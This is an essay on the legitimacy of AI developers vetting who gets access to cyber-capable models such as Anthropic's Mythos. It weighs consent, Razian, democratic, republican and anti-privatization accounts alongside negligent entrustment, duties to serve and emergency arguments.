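*Asymmetry by Design*, the June 2025 paper on favoring cyber defenders, proposes a common method for developers, with three levels of access for three levels of risk. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and by default deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. They would choose users based on how securely an organization could handle the model and how much the rest of society depended on that organization. A maker of widely used software would therefore get access before a small shop.

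The method would give developers a shared vocabulary, but it wouldn't ensure that they make the same decisions. The paper presents its levels as flexible guidance and leaves each developer to rate both its own model and the applicant, so one company could grant a water utility access and another could refuse it, even if both followed every step.

Comcast's policy staff addressed the problem from the perspective of companies applying for access, in papers of May and September 2026 for Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program. The second paper, which sets out the "IGI Framework", contains the company's proposals for published rules and for NIST criteria on hacking skills. In it, the staff argued that operators of critical infrastructure "should not have to rely on vendor claims alone", according to Broadband Breakfast. A common test would help to decide which models need restrictions,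 but it would help less in deciding who should have access to them, because a model's score doesn't show whether a regional telephone company is a safe user.

The September paper also calls for Gold Eagle, the White House's clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, to collect findings, remove duplicates and pass on the rest. This could reduce the harm of a wrongful refusal, because an organization without access would still learn about flaws that others had found in its software, but not about flaws in systems that only it uses.

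The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the organization most likely to host a shared blocklist. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. That agreement falls well short of a common standard for admitting users, and it would not bind developers outside the group.

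### Openly downloadable models

No such standard restricts open-weight models, which anyone can use without applying. If a sixth developer in the earlier example released an open-weight model as capable as the other five, every legitimate applicant would have access, but the malicious applicant's chance of access would also rise to 100%, whatever the first five developers did. Nobody could monitor what he did with a copy on his own computer.

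How much this matters depends on how far the open models lag. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) compared several of them in October. On a test of command-line work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6, Kimi K3 scored 88.3, and Beam scored 80.1. The test measures programming, not hacking, but Anthropic attributes Mythos's skill at finding flaws to its strength in programming.

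Attackers and defenders also need more than a model. Flynn argues that smaller open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs and that their users have to build their own tools. Google has an interest in this argument because it sells the alternative. Users may not have to build their own tools for long, since Cogent Security already offers software that supplies tools and controls to any capable model, including open-weight ones.

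Common criteria would therefore need a rule for lifting restrictions as well as for imposing them. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers may do better to promote a capability widely once open models match it.

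## What makes authority over other people's access legitimate?

If developers adopted common criteria, an applicant refused by one company would have fewer others to try, so it would matter more whether the people who wrote the criteria had any right to bind her. Philosophers have mostly asked this question about states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), for instance, treats legitimacy as a virtue of political institutions and their decisions. A company isn't a political institution, so it's unclear how far the philosophers' answers apply to it.

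A developer that vets users affects at least three groups. Approved users have to follow its rules and can lose their access. Refused applicants are denied an option that others have. Everyone else bears the risk. For example, a hospital's patients suffer if the developer admits an attacker, and also if it turns away the engineer who would have repaired the hospital's systems. Philosophers disagree about vetting partly because they begin by considering different groups.

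### Consent

The simplest source of authority is agreement. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) defends a version of John Locke's view that one person may rule another only with her consent. He distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy, which he thinks most of his contemporaries confuse. A state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. It is legitimate toward a particular person only if it has the right to impose and enforce duties on her, which on this view requires her free and informed consent. Simmons compares the state to a business, which can be efficient, generous and useful to its willing clients without gaining any right to make anyone else a client.

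An approved user of OpenAI's Daybreak has agreed to test only systems she has permission to test, so on this view OpenAI may hold her to that. Her consent covers less where she couldn't know what she was agreeing to, as with OpenAI's power to withdraw access over an unspecified "eligibility or policy decision". A refused applicant has agreed to nothing, but OpenAI hasn't placed her under any duty either. It has declined to deal with her, so she is in the same position as before she applied.

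Under consent theory, private vetting is therefore easier to justify than public licensing, because a licensing law would bind people who never agreed to it. Simmons does think that everyone has a natural duty not to harm others directly, so a developer that knowingly sold attack tools to a thief would do wrong regardless of any agreement. But a licensing law would also restrict careful developers and honest users.

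Simmons rejects the idea, which many social scientists take from Max Weber, that a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe it is. People have often felt loyal to rulers who merely had power over them, and a state could produce such loyalty by indoctrination. By the same reasoning, even if security researchers trusted Anthropic, their trust would not make its authority over them legitimate.

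The main problem with the consent test is that hardly any government passes it. Morris (1995), in *Review of A. John Simmons, On the Edge of Anarchy*, notes that the test implies most existing states lack legitimacy, since few citizens have given the voluntary and informed consent it requires. A new licensing agency would fail for the same reason. A company would also fail with respect to the hospital's patients, who never agreed to bear the risk of the company's mistakes.

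### Raz's service conception

Under Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), one party normally has legitimate authority over someone if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A further condition protects private life by limiting authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. For example, a woman should choose her own husband even if a matchmaker might choose better.

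A penetration tester already has reasons to protect her client, avoid breaking its systems and keep her exploits away from criminals. OpenAI tests its models and monitors how people use them, so it may know better than she does when an exploit is likely to do damage. If it does, she will achieve those aims better by staying within the limits OpenAI sets, and this gives the company legitimate authority over her on that question, even though nobody elected or appointed it.

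In *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, Marmor distinguishes two ways to meet Raz's test. An authority may know better than its subjects, or it may be better placed to solve a collective action problem, in which people acting separately get a result that none of them wants. Developers have a decent claim to know better. Their claim to be better placed to solve collective action problems is weaker while each sets its own rules, and a single licensor might have a stronger one.

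On Raz's account, authority also varies from person to person. He observed that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. A veteran exploit developer could claim the same exemption from OpenAI's authority. A thief could not, because Raz thought people have reasons not to harm others whether or not they care. The thief would act better on those reasons if he accepted the company's refusal to give him access. Whether an honest applicant should accept a refusal depends on how often the company misjudges people like her.

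A researcher who is refused access can't easily compare OpenAI's mistakes with those of a rival or a regulator. This difficulty is practical, but Placani makes a related criticism of Raz in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Raz's account requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani doubts that this condition holds up.

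Other critics think Raz leaves out something more basic. Marmor quotes him as saying that democracy is justified "only if it leads, by and large, to good government", and replies that in public affairs a fair procedure matters as well as a sound decision. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* likewise argues that Raz's test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, and David Estlund has objected that knowing better does not by itself give anyone authority over others. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considered the objection that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps formed by consent or by membership in a community. If authority does require such a bond, a company with users in dozens of countries will have trouble forming one.

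### An equal say

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) starts from the fact that people who live under the same laws disagree about what justice requires. Each has an interest in having her judgment respected, and they can still treat one another as equals, in a way everyone can see, if each has an equal say in settling the dispute. Christiano calls this public equality. It gives a democratic assembly its authority and also limits that authority. An assembly that knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights no longer treats people as equals, so it loses its authority on that matter.

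Reasonable people disagree about how much risk of attack to accept in exchange for faster repairs, and about whether a hospital should get a model before a bank. When Anthropic settles these questions, only its employees' judgment counts. On Christiano's account, that seems to wrong the people left out, even if Anthropic decides well. He leaves choices about how to live to individuals, whom liberal rights protect, and a company might claim that choosing its customers is a private choice too. That claim gets weaker as the choice affects more people who aren't its customers.

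Deciding who should get a vote is harder. Christiano's argument applies most clearly in what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with everyone else's. He thinks many modern states are common worlds. But vetted access crosses borders. An American statute would replace OpenAI's judgment with that of American voters and their representatives, and a German hospital would have no more say than before. The philosopher Cindy Holder argued that the boundaries of common worlds are uncertain and shifting, and Christiano agreed with much of her point.

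Even within one country, people don't have equal stakes in every access decision. A penetration tester may lose her livelihood over a refusal that her neighbor never hears about. Unequal stakes are less of a problem for the general rules, since an attack on the power grid would affect them both.

### Freedom from arbitrary power

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in her choices at will, however unlikely he is to do so. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, contrasts this with two simpler ideas of freedom, in which a person is free if nobody interferes with her, or if there is no risk that anybody will.

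Anthropic's power to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" is of this kind, even if Anthropic uses it considerately. Turning down an applicant may also be interference, although it looks less like it because it only leaves her without something. Pettit allowed that a failure to act could count, and one of his examples was a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. A water company with serious flaws in its systems is in much the same position as the pharmacist's customer if it has only one developer to turn to, but it is much freer if four others would take its application.

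Pettit's remedy is to control power rather than abolish it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argued that a government does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling what it does. A public licensor that gave no reasons and heard no appeals would not meet that standard, and neither would a company that did the same. A company that had to answer to an outside tribunal might do better than either.

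Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that freedom depends on how probable interference is, rather than merely on whether it is possible. Almost anyone could interfere with us if enough other people went along with it, so a standard based on possibility risks counting everyone as dominated. They might add that a careful hospital has little to fear if the developer has strong commercial reasons never to cut it off. Pettit would answer that the hospital is safe only as long as the developer continues to see its interests that way. His answer seems right for a hospital with one possible supplier, but overstated for a researcher who can switch suppliers in an afternoon.

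### Private hands and public functions

Some philosophers object specifically to private organizations doing the state's work. In *The Privatized State* (2020), Cordelli argues that a privatized government cannot rule legitimately. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought that people's rights could be secure only under a common law, and that everyone therefore had a duty to live under one.

1. People are free only if their rights and duties do not depend on the will of some other private person.
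2. Laws leave gaps, so whoever carries them out has to decide what some of those rights and duties are.
3. A public official can decide on everyone's behalf, provided that the law authorizes her and she works within the right institutions.
4. A private organization can't, because it acts on its own will even when it means well.

A government that outsources enough of its work therefore returns its citizens to a "precivil condition", which earlier philosophers called the state of nature.

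Simmons would dispute the Kantian starting point. He asks why someone who respects other people's rights but declines to join their state would be wronging them. The contrast between officials and companies is also open to doubt. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* argues that policymaking by public bureaucracies faces challenges similar to those Cordelli raises against privatization. An unelected official who invents a rule to fill a gap in a statute may be following her own judgment as much as a contractor would.

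Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel gave a different argument in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013). They held that some acts achieve their purpose only if the state performs them. Their main example is punishment, which expresses a political community's condemnation of a crime. A company that locks people up for a fee can't condemn anyone on the community's behalf, because to act in the state's name, a person must defer to the state's view of the public interest instead of her own. Dorfman and Harel thought this deference was possible only within a practice that politicians could continually guide, such as a civil service. In *Against Privatisation as Such* (2016), they added that privatization weakens citizens' engagement with, and shared responsibility for, what is done to others.

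The claim about deference is weaker than it seems. Legislatures shield central banks and many regulators from politicians, yet few people think those bodies have stopped acting for the state. A contractor under close public direction might defer more faithfully than they do.

In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argued that many American workplaces are private governments, since employers can dismiss workers for what they do off duty. She uses "government" for any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and calls it private if the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to hold it to account. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same volume that workers can leave, and that competition for them restrains employers.

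This description fits approved users better than refused applicants. An approved user works under rules she had no part in writing, and the developer monitors her and can cut off her access, whereas a refused applicant is under nobody's orders. Cowen's reply also applies, at least to users who can easily switch.

### Is vetting a public function?

Icardi (2024), in a commentary on *The Privatized State*, explains that Cordelli asks when a government may delegate its responsibilities. No government delegated anything to Anthropic in April 2026. Read literally, the argument against privatization doesn't apply, because Anthropic didn't take over any task the state had been doing.

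That reading is too lenient toward the company, because Cordelli's underlying worry is that private wills determine people's rights and duties, which can happen without any contract or statute. Lazar notes that private companies also govern areas of life that states have left "functionally ungoverned". Under his definition, governing involves setting and enforcing rules and shaping the power that people have over one another. A developer does all of this when it decides who may have a powerful tool for breaking into other people's computers.

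A company that decides who can use an AI model that finds flaws in widely used software is also deciding how much risk millions of people should bear. Legislatures and public agencies usually make that decision for explosives and prescription drugs. Choosing which hospitals and utilities get a scarce defensive tool first is also much like allocating a scarce vaccine. The company's best defense is that refusing a customer is an ordinary private act. A locksmith who won't sell lockpicks to strangers governs nobody, and the strangers keep every right they had, but the locksmith's choice affects only a few people in one town.

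Some vetting is clerical, such as checking that a passport is genuine, and it makes little difference to anyone's freedom whether a company or a ministry does it. Setting the criteria, ranking groups of applicants and deciding how much risk to accept are much closer to public functions. Dorfman and Harel's argument about punishment doesn't cover even these tasks, because keeping an exploit from a thief protects people equally well whoever does it. Their later argument does cover them, since citizens can hardly feel responsible for criteria that a company set on its own.

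### What, how and who

Lazar judges any exercise of power by three standards: substantive justification (what the power is for), procedural legitimacy (how it is used), and proper authority (who holds it). A developer could meet the first by giving capabilities to people who will use them well and keeping them from people who won't. To meet the second, it would have to treat like cases alike, explain its decisions, let the people affected challenge them, and accept outside review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. Whether it meets the third depends on whether the decision was the developer's to make.

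The standards are separate because they answer different objections to power. Even when it is used well, power can limit a person's freedom, put her below someone who should be her equal, and prevent people from shaping the common terms of their lives. Strict procedures help with freedom and equality because they limit what the powerful can do to any one person. But even with strict procedures, a community that had no part in deciding who governs an important area of its life isn't governing itself in that area.

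In Lazar's example from the COVID-19 pandemic, public health authorities wanted phone apps that could trace an infected person's contacts, but the apps would work properly on iPhones and Android phones only if they used a protocol from Apple and Google. The companies chose a decentralized design that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the health authorities of democratic countries, not two phone companies, had the authority to make that choice.

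Mythos is a close parallel. Anthropic also had to weigh the public benefit of early repairs against that of preventing misuse, and it controlled a technology that officials couldn't easily replace. Even if it had chosen every partner correctly, explained each refusal and given unsuccessful applicants a fair hearing, nobody outside the company would have decided that partners should come from large software suppliers first. Nor could anyone outside have changed that order without Anthropic's agreement or some unrelated legal power.

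Lazar treats proper authority as partly a matter of degree. The more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more it matters that the right to run it comes from them. He measures power by how strongly it affects a person, how much of her life it covers, and how many people are subject to it. A refusal may affect a utility strongly, but vetted access covers a narrow range of anyone's choices. Public authority therefore matters more for setting the criteria, which affect everyone exposed to an attack, than for handling one application.

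He also accepts that an exercise of power might do enough good to override the objections to it without resolving them. So the argument doesn't imply that Anthropic should have released Mythos to everyone while it waited for a mandate. Withholding the model in the spring of 2026 could have been right even if the decision belonged to someone else.

### One record, opposite verdicts

Suppose a company has vetted applicants for three years. Auditors find that it approves one in fifty malicious applicants and refuses one in twenty legitimate ones. It gives reasons for refusals, and its own staff reconsider them on request. The legislature proposes a licensing agency that would make twice as many errors of both kinds but whose decisions could be appealed to the courts.

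| Account | Who should decide? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | The company, for users who accept its terms; neither, for people who have agreed to nothing | Personal consent |
| Raz | Probably the company | Fewer errors |
| Christiano | The agency | Citizens have an equal say in the legislature that creates it |
| Pettit | The agency, unless the company accepts outside review | Someone independent can overturn a decision |
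| Cordelli | The agency | It acts under a public mandate |

Raz's verdict is the least secure because it depends on facts that could change. A single agency would stop attackers from trying one developer after another, which might make up for its higher error rate. If the company's staff grew careless, Raz would support the agency instead. Cordelli would reject the company however accurate it became, because she objects to the kind of body it is. Christiano would presumably say that the agency's extra errors give the legislature a reason to vote for something better, but don't entitle the company to ignore the vote.

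With 2,000 legitimate applicants, the agency would wrongly refuse 200 and the company 100. Anyone defending the agency has to tell the additional 100 that having a public body decide is worth their being wrongly refused, while anyone defending the company has to tell everyone else to live with rules they can't change, on the grounds that somebody competent wrote them.

### Five tests

None of these accounts is generally accepted, so a practical standard has to draw on several of them, as the following tests do. At least one account supports each test, but under at least one other the test is either invalid or only a means of getting better results.

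| Test | What to ask | Who supports it | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Did the people affected, or a body that represents them, give the gatekeeper this power? | Simmons, Christiano, Cordelli, Lazar | Raz |
| Impartiality | Does the gatekeeper judge applicants without favoring itself or its friends? | Christiano, Cordelli | Simmons, for a company choosing customers |
| Consistency | Would a similar applicant get the same answer? | Lazar, Christiano | Simmons, beyond what the company has promised |
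| Contestability | Can an applicant learn the reasons and have someone independent review them? | Pettit, Lazar | Raz, if reviews don't improve decisions |
| Competence | Does the gatekeeper make few enough mistakes of both kinds? | Raz | Simmons, Christiano and Cordelli, as a source of authority |

Supporters of authorization mean different things by it. Simmons wants each person's own agreement, which a developer can get from its users but not from bystanders. Christiano and Cordelli want a decision by institutions that speak for everyone, including people who voted against it. No arrangement could get the individual consent of everyone exposed to a cyberattack, so only this kind of public mandate could cover the criteria for access.

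A developer can be consistent without being impartial, for example by refusing every applicant who works for a competitor. If it drew lots among equally qualified applicants, it would be impartial even though two similar people might get different answers. Raz has no objection to requiring either impartiality or consistency where doing so leads to better decisions. Simmons would see a developer choosing among customers roughly as he would a grocer, who can serve his friends first without wronging anyone. That comparison is weaker when the developer is the only source of a defense that a hospital needs.

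The reviewer in the contestability test doesn't have to be elected. Christiano accepts that courts may strike down an assembly's laws if they reliably catch violations of public equality and leave other laws alone, though he isn't sure that American courts do. He judges courts by their results and thinks it's better for the assembly to decide properly in the first place. A body that reviewed access decisions could meet a similar standard by reversing most of the wrongful refusals that reach it without admitting many dangerous applicants.

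Competence might give a gatekeeper the right to decide, or it might only be necessary for having that right. Raz can accept the first, stronger claim, and the others can accept the second, since a public mandate to vet applicants would be of little use if the agency approved most of the attackers who applied.

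## Does owning a model give its developer the right to decide?

None of those tests asks who owns the model. Many people would start there, because Anthropic built Mythos at its own expense and can switch it off. The ownership argument has three steps:

1. The developer owns the model.
2. Owners may choose their customers.
3. So the developer may choose who gets the model's dangerous capabilities.

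American law mostly supports the second step, since a company doesn't normally need a good reason to turn a customer away. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognized a manufacturer's right to choose whom it deals with, as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

Anthropic owns Mythos, but Mythos finds flaws in software that belongs to other people. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had powerful ways to break into almost every well-known software project. A surveyor may refuse to rent out her instruments, but if she notices while testing them that a neighbor's wall is about to fall, owning the instruments doesn't excuse her silence. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it reported flaws to the people who maintain the software and promised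 to publish the details once the flaws were fixed. Ownership is therefore a better argument for controlling the model than for controlling information about the flaws it has already found.

### The duty to refuse

A second argument is based on responsibility. A supplier who can foresee that a customer will do serious harm has a duty to refuse them, and anyone with a duty to refuse must also have the right to do so. This argument would apply even to a company that rented its model from someone else.

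American courts enforce a version of this duty, called negligent entrustment. Someone who supplies a dangerous thing can be liable for the resulting physical harm if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to misuse it. Most cases involve cars and guns, but *Negligent Commercial Transactions* (1988), a law-review note, also lists suits over construction cranes and gasoline.

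In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc.* (2016), a mother had telephoned a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. Two days later he sold the daughter one, and within an hour she had killed her father with it. The shop's owner had told his staff never to refuse a buyer who passed the background check. The Supreme Court of Missouri let the mother's negligent entrustment claim go ahead, without deciding whether the shop was liable.

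A developer that approved everyone with a genuine ID would repeat the shop's mistake. OpenAI reserves the right to refuse applicants who complete every step. This looks unfair to the applicants, but it lets the company act on a warning like the mother's.

The law doesn't fit AI models neatly. Texas courts don't apply negligent entrustment to sellers, because a seller gives up control of the product, according to Everytown Law's *VI. Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a guide from the legal arm of a gun-control group. A developer that releases open weights is similar to a seller, but one that hosts a model on its own servers keeps control, so it is more like someone who lends out a car. A related rule, quoted in an article from the Colorado Bar Association, covers any thing or activity "under the control of the actor", which describes a hosted model better than a rule about physical goods.

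Cyberattacks also cause mostly financial losses, but negligent entrustment covers physical harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend negligence law to some economic injuries caused by AI models. Until they do, a patient injured when an attack shuts down a hospital would probably have a stronger claim than a bank that lost money.

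The duty is also narrow, because it depends on what the supplier knew about a particular person. Everytown Law describes a federal case in New York in which the plaintiffs argued that selling a certain rifle to anyone would be negligent. The judge held that this wasn't negligent entrustment. The duty therefore supports turning away an applicant who shows signs of planning an attack, but it doesn't help a developer justify serving software suppliers before hospitals or excluding every researcher who lacks an employer.

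### From refusing to governing

Refusing one customer is very different from governing a field. A developer's control over access becomes more like governing when its conditions extend to decisions that belong to its customers, and when the applicants it refuses have no alternative supplier.

Suppose a hospital uses Mythos and finds a flaw in its patient-records system. Anthropic may decide whether the model will write an exploit to confirm the flaw. But the hospital should decide whether to shut the system down overnight for repairs, because it knows which patients need their records and will be held responsible for the result. Wang (2026) makes this distinction for business uses of AI in general in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. He accepts that developers should have strong authority over the release of dangerous capabilities, but argues that the organizations that carry out particular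 actions should have the final say over them. He warns that developers would otherwise have "authority without consequence".

Wang is promoting his own system for approving and recording what AI agents do, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. A bigger problem is that most of the harm from a cyberattack falls on people other than the developer and the user. A penetration tester who breaks into the wrong network won't bear most of the damage, so on Wang's reasoning she too has a weak claim to the final say.

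### When owners have to serve

The law has long limited some owners' freedom to refuse service, often in trades whose customers had few alternatives. In a 1701 dissent, the English judge Sir John Holt argued that a traveler whose horse had lost a shoe could sue a blacksmith who refused to replace it, because anyone who takes up a public trade must serve the public. The table lists four such limits.

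| Rule | When it applies | What the owner must do | Does it reach a developer with a scarce capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public callings | A business offers the public a service that people depend on, as innkeepers do | Serve anyone who can pay, unless there is good reason not to | Partly: applicants may depend on the model, but a program for chosen partners isn't an open offer |
| Common carriers | A business carries goods, passengers or messages for the public | Serve customers on reasonable and equal terms | Probably not, unless a legislature extends the rule |
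| Essential facilities | A monopolist controls something its rivals need, can't reasonably duplicate and could feasibly share | Give rivals access | Rarely: most applicants are customers, and other developers may soon catch up |
| Anti-discrimination law | A business refuses someone because of race or another protected characteristic | Disregard that characteristic | Yes, but it leaves most other grounds for refusal open |

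Scholars disagree about why public callings, such as blacksmithing, carried a duty to serve. Some attribute the duty to scarcity, and in April 2026 Anthropic closely resembled a blacksmith with no competitor nearby. Others attribute it to the business's open offer to serve the public. On that account, Anthropic owed strangers nothing in April because it hadn't offered them Mythos, but its October program invites any security professional to apply, which brings it closer to having the duty.

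The essential-facilities rule is weaker than the table suggests. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected it, and warned about the costs of forcing companies to share. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on antitrust and AI, therefore expects American courts to be reluctant to order broad access. It proposes a lighter duty, under which AI companies that control a bottleneck would have to offer fair terms to similar customers and settle disputes quickly. A follow-up, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), adds that a company that offers different levels of capability to different classes of customer should have to publish its reasons before enforcing the restriction. Both papers focus mainly on competition, but a small utility would benefit from the same rule.

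Even the strictest of these duties allows refusals for good cause. A carrier could turn away dangerous goods, and an innkeeper could turn away a violent guest. If a court or legislature extended such a duty to Anthropic, the company could still refuse a suspected attacker, but it would have to treat equally safe applicants alike.

### Withholding and choosing

Some criticism of Project Glasswing distinguishes between withholding a model from everyone, which treats all potential users alike, and giving access only to selected users, which doesn't. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, calls the decision to hold Mythos back "evidence of seriousness". But Schneier and Lie object to a private company deciding which infrastructure to defend first, because the people harmed by the company's oversights "never had a say".

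On a stricter version of this view, a developer has the right to withhold a capability from everyone but not to choose who gets it. Schneier and Lie don't go that far. They want academics and specialists in fields such as medical devices to have access too, and they conclude that a for-profit company should not make such release decisions at all.

The stricter view has some merit. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, other people are roughly where they would have been if it had never built the model. If it chooses recipients, it gives them an advantage over others, since a bank with access can find flaws that a competing bank can't. The developer also has to make political judgments. Even under a modest rule such as "defenders first", it must decide whether an American software supplier should come before a foreign government's cybersecurity agency.

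According to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, the European Commission negotiated for several weeks before Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The offer came after EU officials met the company's managers in San Francisco. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model.

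But withholding a model from everyone also leads to loss of life and property, because the flaws exist whether or not defenders can look for them. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It has also estimated that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year. If keeping Mythos from defenders for a year raised that cost by a tenth of 1%, the increase would be $500 million. The percentage is hypothetical, and Anthropic benefits when people take the threat seriously, but the true increase is unlikely to be zero. Once attackers have similar models, defenders without one are worse off than they were before such models existed.

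Withholding a model doesn't treat everyone alike either, because the developer's own employees can still use it. In *The Mythos Paradox*, the commentator benvanroo asks what else Anthropic could have done: "Sit on it? Ship it broadly?" He concludes that Anthropic took the most responsible option available, but he still objects to Anthropic being the one to decide.

This reply refutes the stricter view, because leaving every defender without the model is also a choice about who bears the risk. But it doesn't show that the developer has to make that choice. A company could use a national agency's list of critical infrastructure to set its priorities, or draw lots among applicants with equally good security. Either method would make the company's own preferences matter less, if there was time to arrange it.

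### The emergency argument

Anthropic justified Glasswing partly by arguing that similar capabilities would soon spread. "We need to act now", it wrote in April. The general argument is that when delay is dangerous and no law assigns the decision to anyone, whoever can prevent the harm may act.

Property law has a similar rule, known as necessity. In 1905 a violent storm trapped a steamship at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, after it had unloaded. The crew kept the ship tied up, and the waves drove it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's supreme court decided that the crew had acted prudently but the ship's owner had to pay for the damage, and nobody thought the owner could keep using the dock after the storm.

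Critics can challenge the comparison because the ship's owner didn't cause the storm, whereas the developer built the dangerous model. As Platformer puts it, Glasswing depends on the uncomfortable premise that protection from dangerous models requires building them first. Anthropic answers that others would soon have built such a model anyway. Even if that is wrong, a developer that creates a danger should still help reduce it. Its role in creating the danger is a reason to make it pay, and perhaps to put someone else in charge afterwards.

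The size of the emergency is also uncertain. Schneier and Lie point out that Anthropic didn't publish how often Mythos flagged sound code, and that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. If such models can already find many of the same flaws, there is less reason to restrict Mythos and more reason to fix the flaws quickly.

The claim that no law applied was stronger in April than it is now. Just Security noted that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers report how they are reducing risks of catastrophic harm but does not let officials stop a release. In June the US Commerce Department found a way to stop releases through export law. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that two weeks later the department let a list of "trusted partners"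 use Mythos 5 without an export license, which meant officials were choosing recipients themselves. Reddie considers the legal basis unsettled because export controls were meant for goods and information that cross borders, while the models stay on American servers.

### How long an emergency lasts

The emergency argument justifies only what the danger requires. In April, that plausibly included delaying public release and giving access first to organizations whose repairs would protect the most people. The argument wouldn't justify favoring valuable customers or imposing conditions unrelated to misuse.

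The company should also account for what it did and, like the ship's owner, bear some of the cost. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The donations may indirectly help organizations Anthropic left out, since many of them run open-source software.

An emergency power should end when safeguards make general release safe, when comparable models are so widely available that restricting one achieves little, or when an accountable body is ready to take over. A company can't be sure when any of these will happen, so it should also set a date when its power lapses unless someone outside the company agrees to extend it. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027, so the end of 2026 would be a reasonable first deadline.

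Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might take over this work "in the medium term". *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* describes the original project as temporary, but with a clear path to becoming permanent and broader. In practice, Anthropic's power over access stopped being temporary in October, when Glasswing's members moved into a standing program that also covers future models. The program may still be a good one, but it needs a different justification, because an emergency created by one model can't justify control over models that don't exist yet.

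A long interim in which companies decide can also delay the legislation that should replace it. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* argues that when a company's voluntary limits substitute for legislation, politicians feel less pressure to legislate. The company can then cite the lack of a law as its reason to keep deciding. Congress's inaction doesn't amount to consent, but after a year or two the cause is unwillingness to act rather than lack of time.

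New models could also produce one emergency after another. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos would "not be the last time" it faced such a challenge. A developer that expects to build another dangerous model can publish its criteria and find an outside reviewer while training it. If it does neither, it can hardly claim once the model is finished that it had no time to consult anyone else.

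## Can a company with money at stake judge applicants fairly?

A developer that publishes its criteria in advance still applies them itself, and it may have a financial stake in the result. Anthropic, for example, could receive applications from a hospital, an investor and a competitor.

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) separates a professional's primary interest, which comes from her duties, from secondary interests such as money. A doctor's primary interest is her patient's health, and her fee is a secondary one. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, American guidance that draws on Thompson's work, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about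 the primary one.

The conflict therefore exists even if nobody ever makes a biased decision. A judge steps aside from her brother's lawsuit before hearing the evidence, even if nobody has accused her of dishonesty. The National Academies give two reasons for not waiting to see whether a decision was biased. Outsiders can rarely establish a decision-maker's motives, and people competent to judge the decision may be unable to do so until the damage is done. An access program has the same difficulty, since a wrongly approved attacker looks like any other customer until he attacks.

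A developer's primary interest when vetting users is to prevent serious harm while getting the capability to people who will use it well. Anthropic accepted that role when it presented Project Glasswing as a way to protect software that billions of people depend on. Choosing between a hospital and a bank would be hard even for an agency with no money at stake, because it sets one part of the primary interest against another. The choice becomes a conflict of interest if the bank is one of Anthropic's largest customers.

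### Pressures in both directions

A developer's most obvious temptation is to favor the companies it depends on for revenue. In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its initial public offering. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue between January and September, and many customers could stop spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Refusing one of those five could lose Anthropic more revenue than refusing every independent researcher who applied.

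Anthropic also depends on the companies that sell its models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. In 2025, 47% of the company's revenue came through their cloud platforms, according to Reuters figures in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*.

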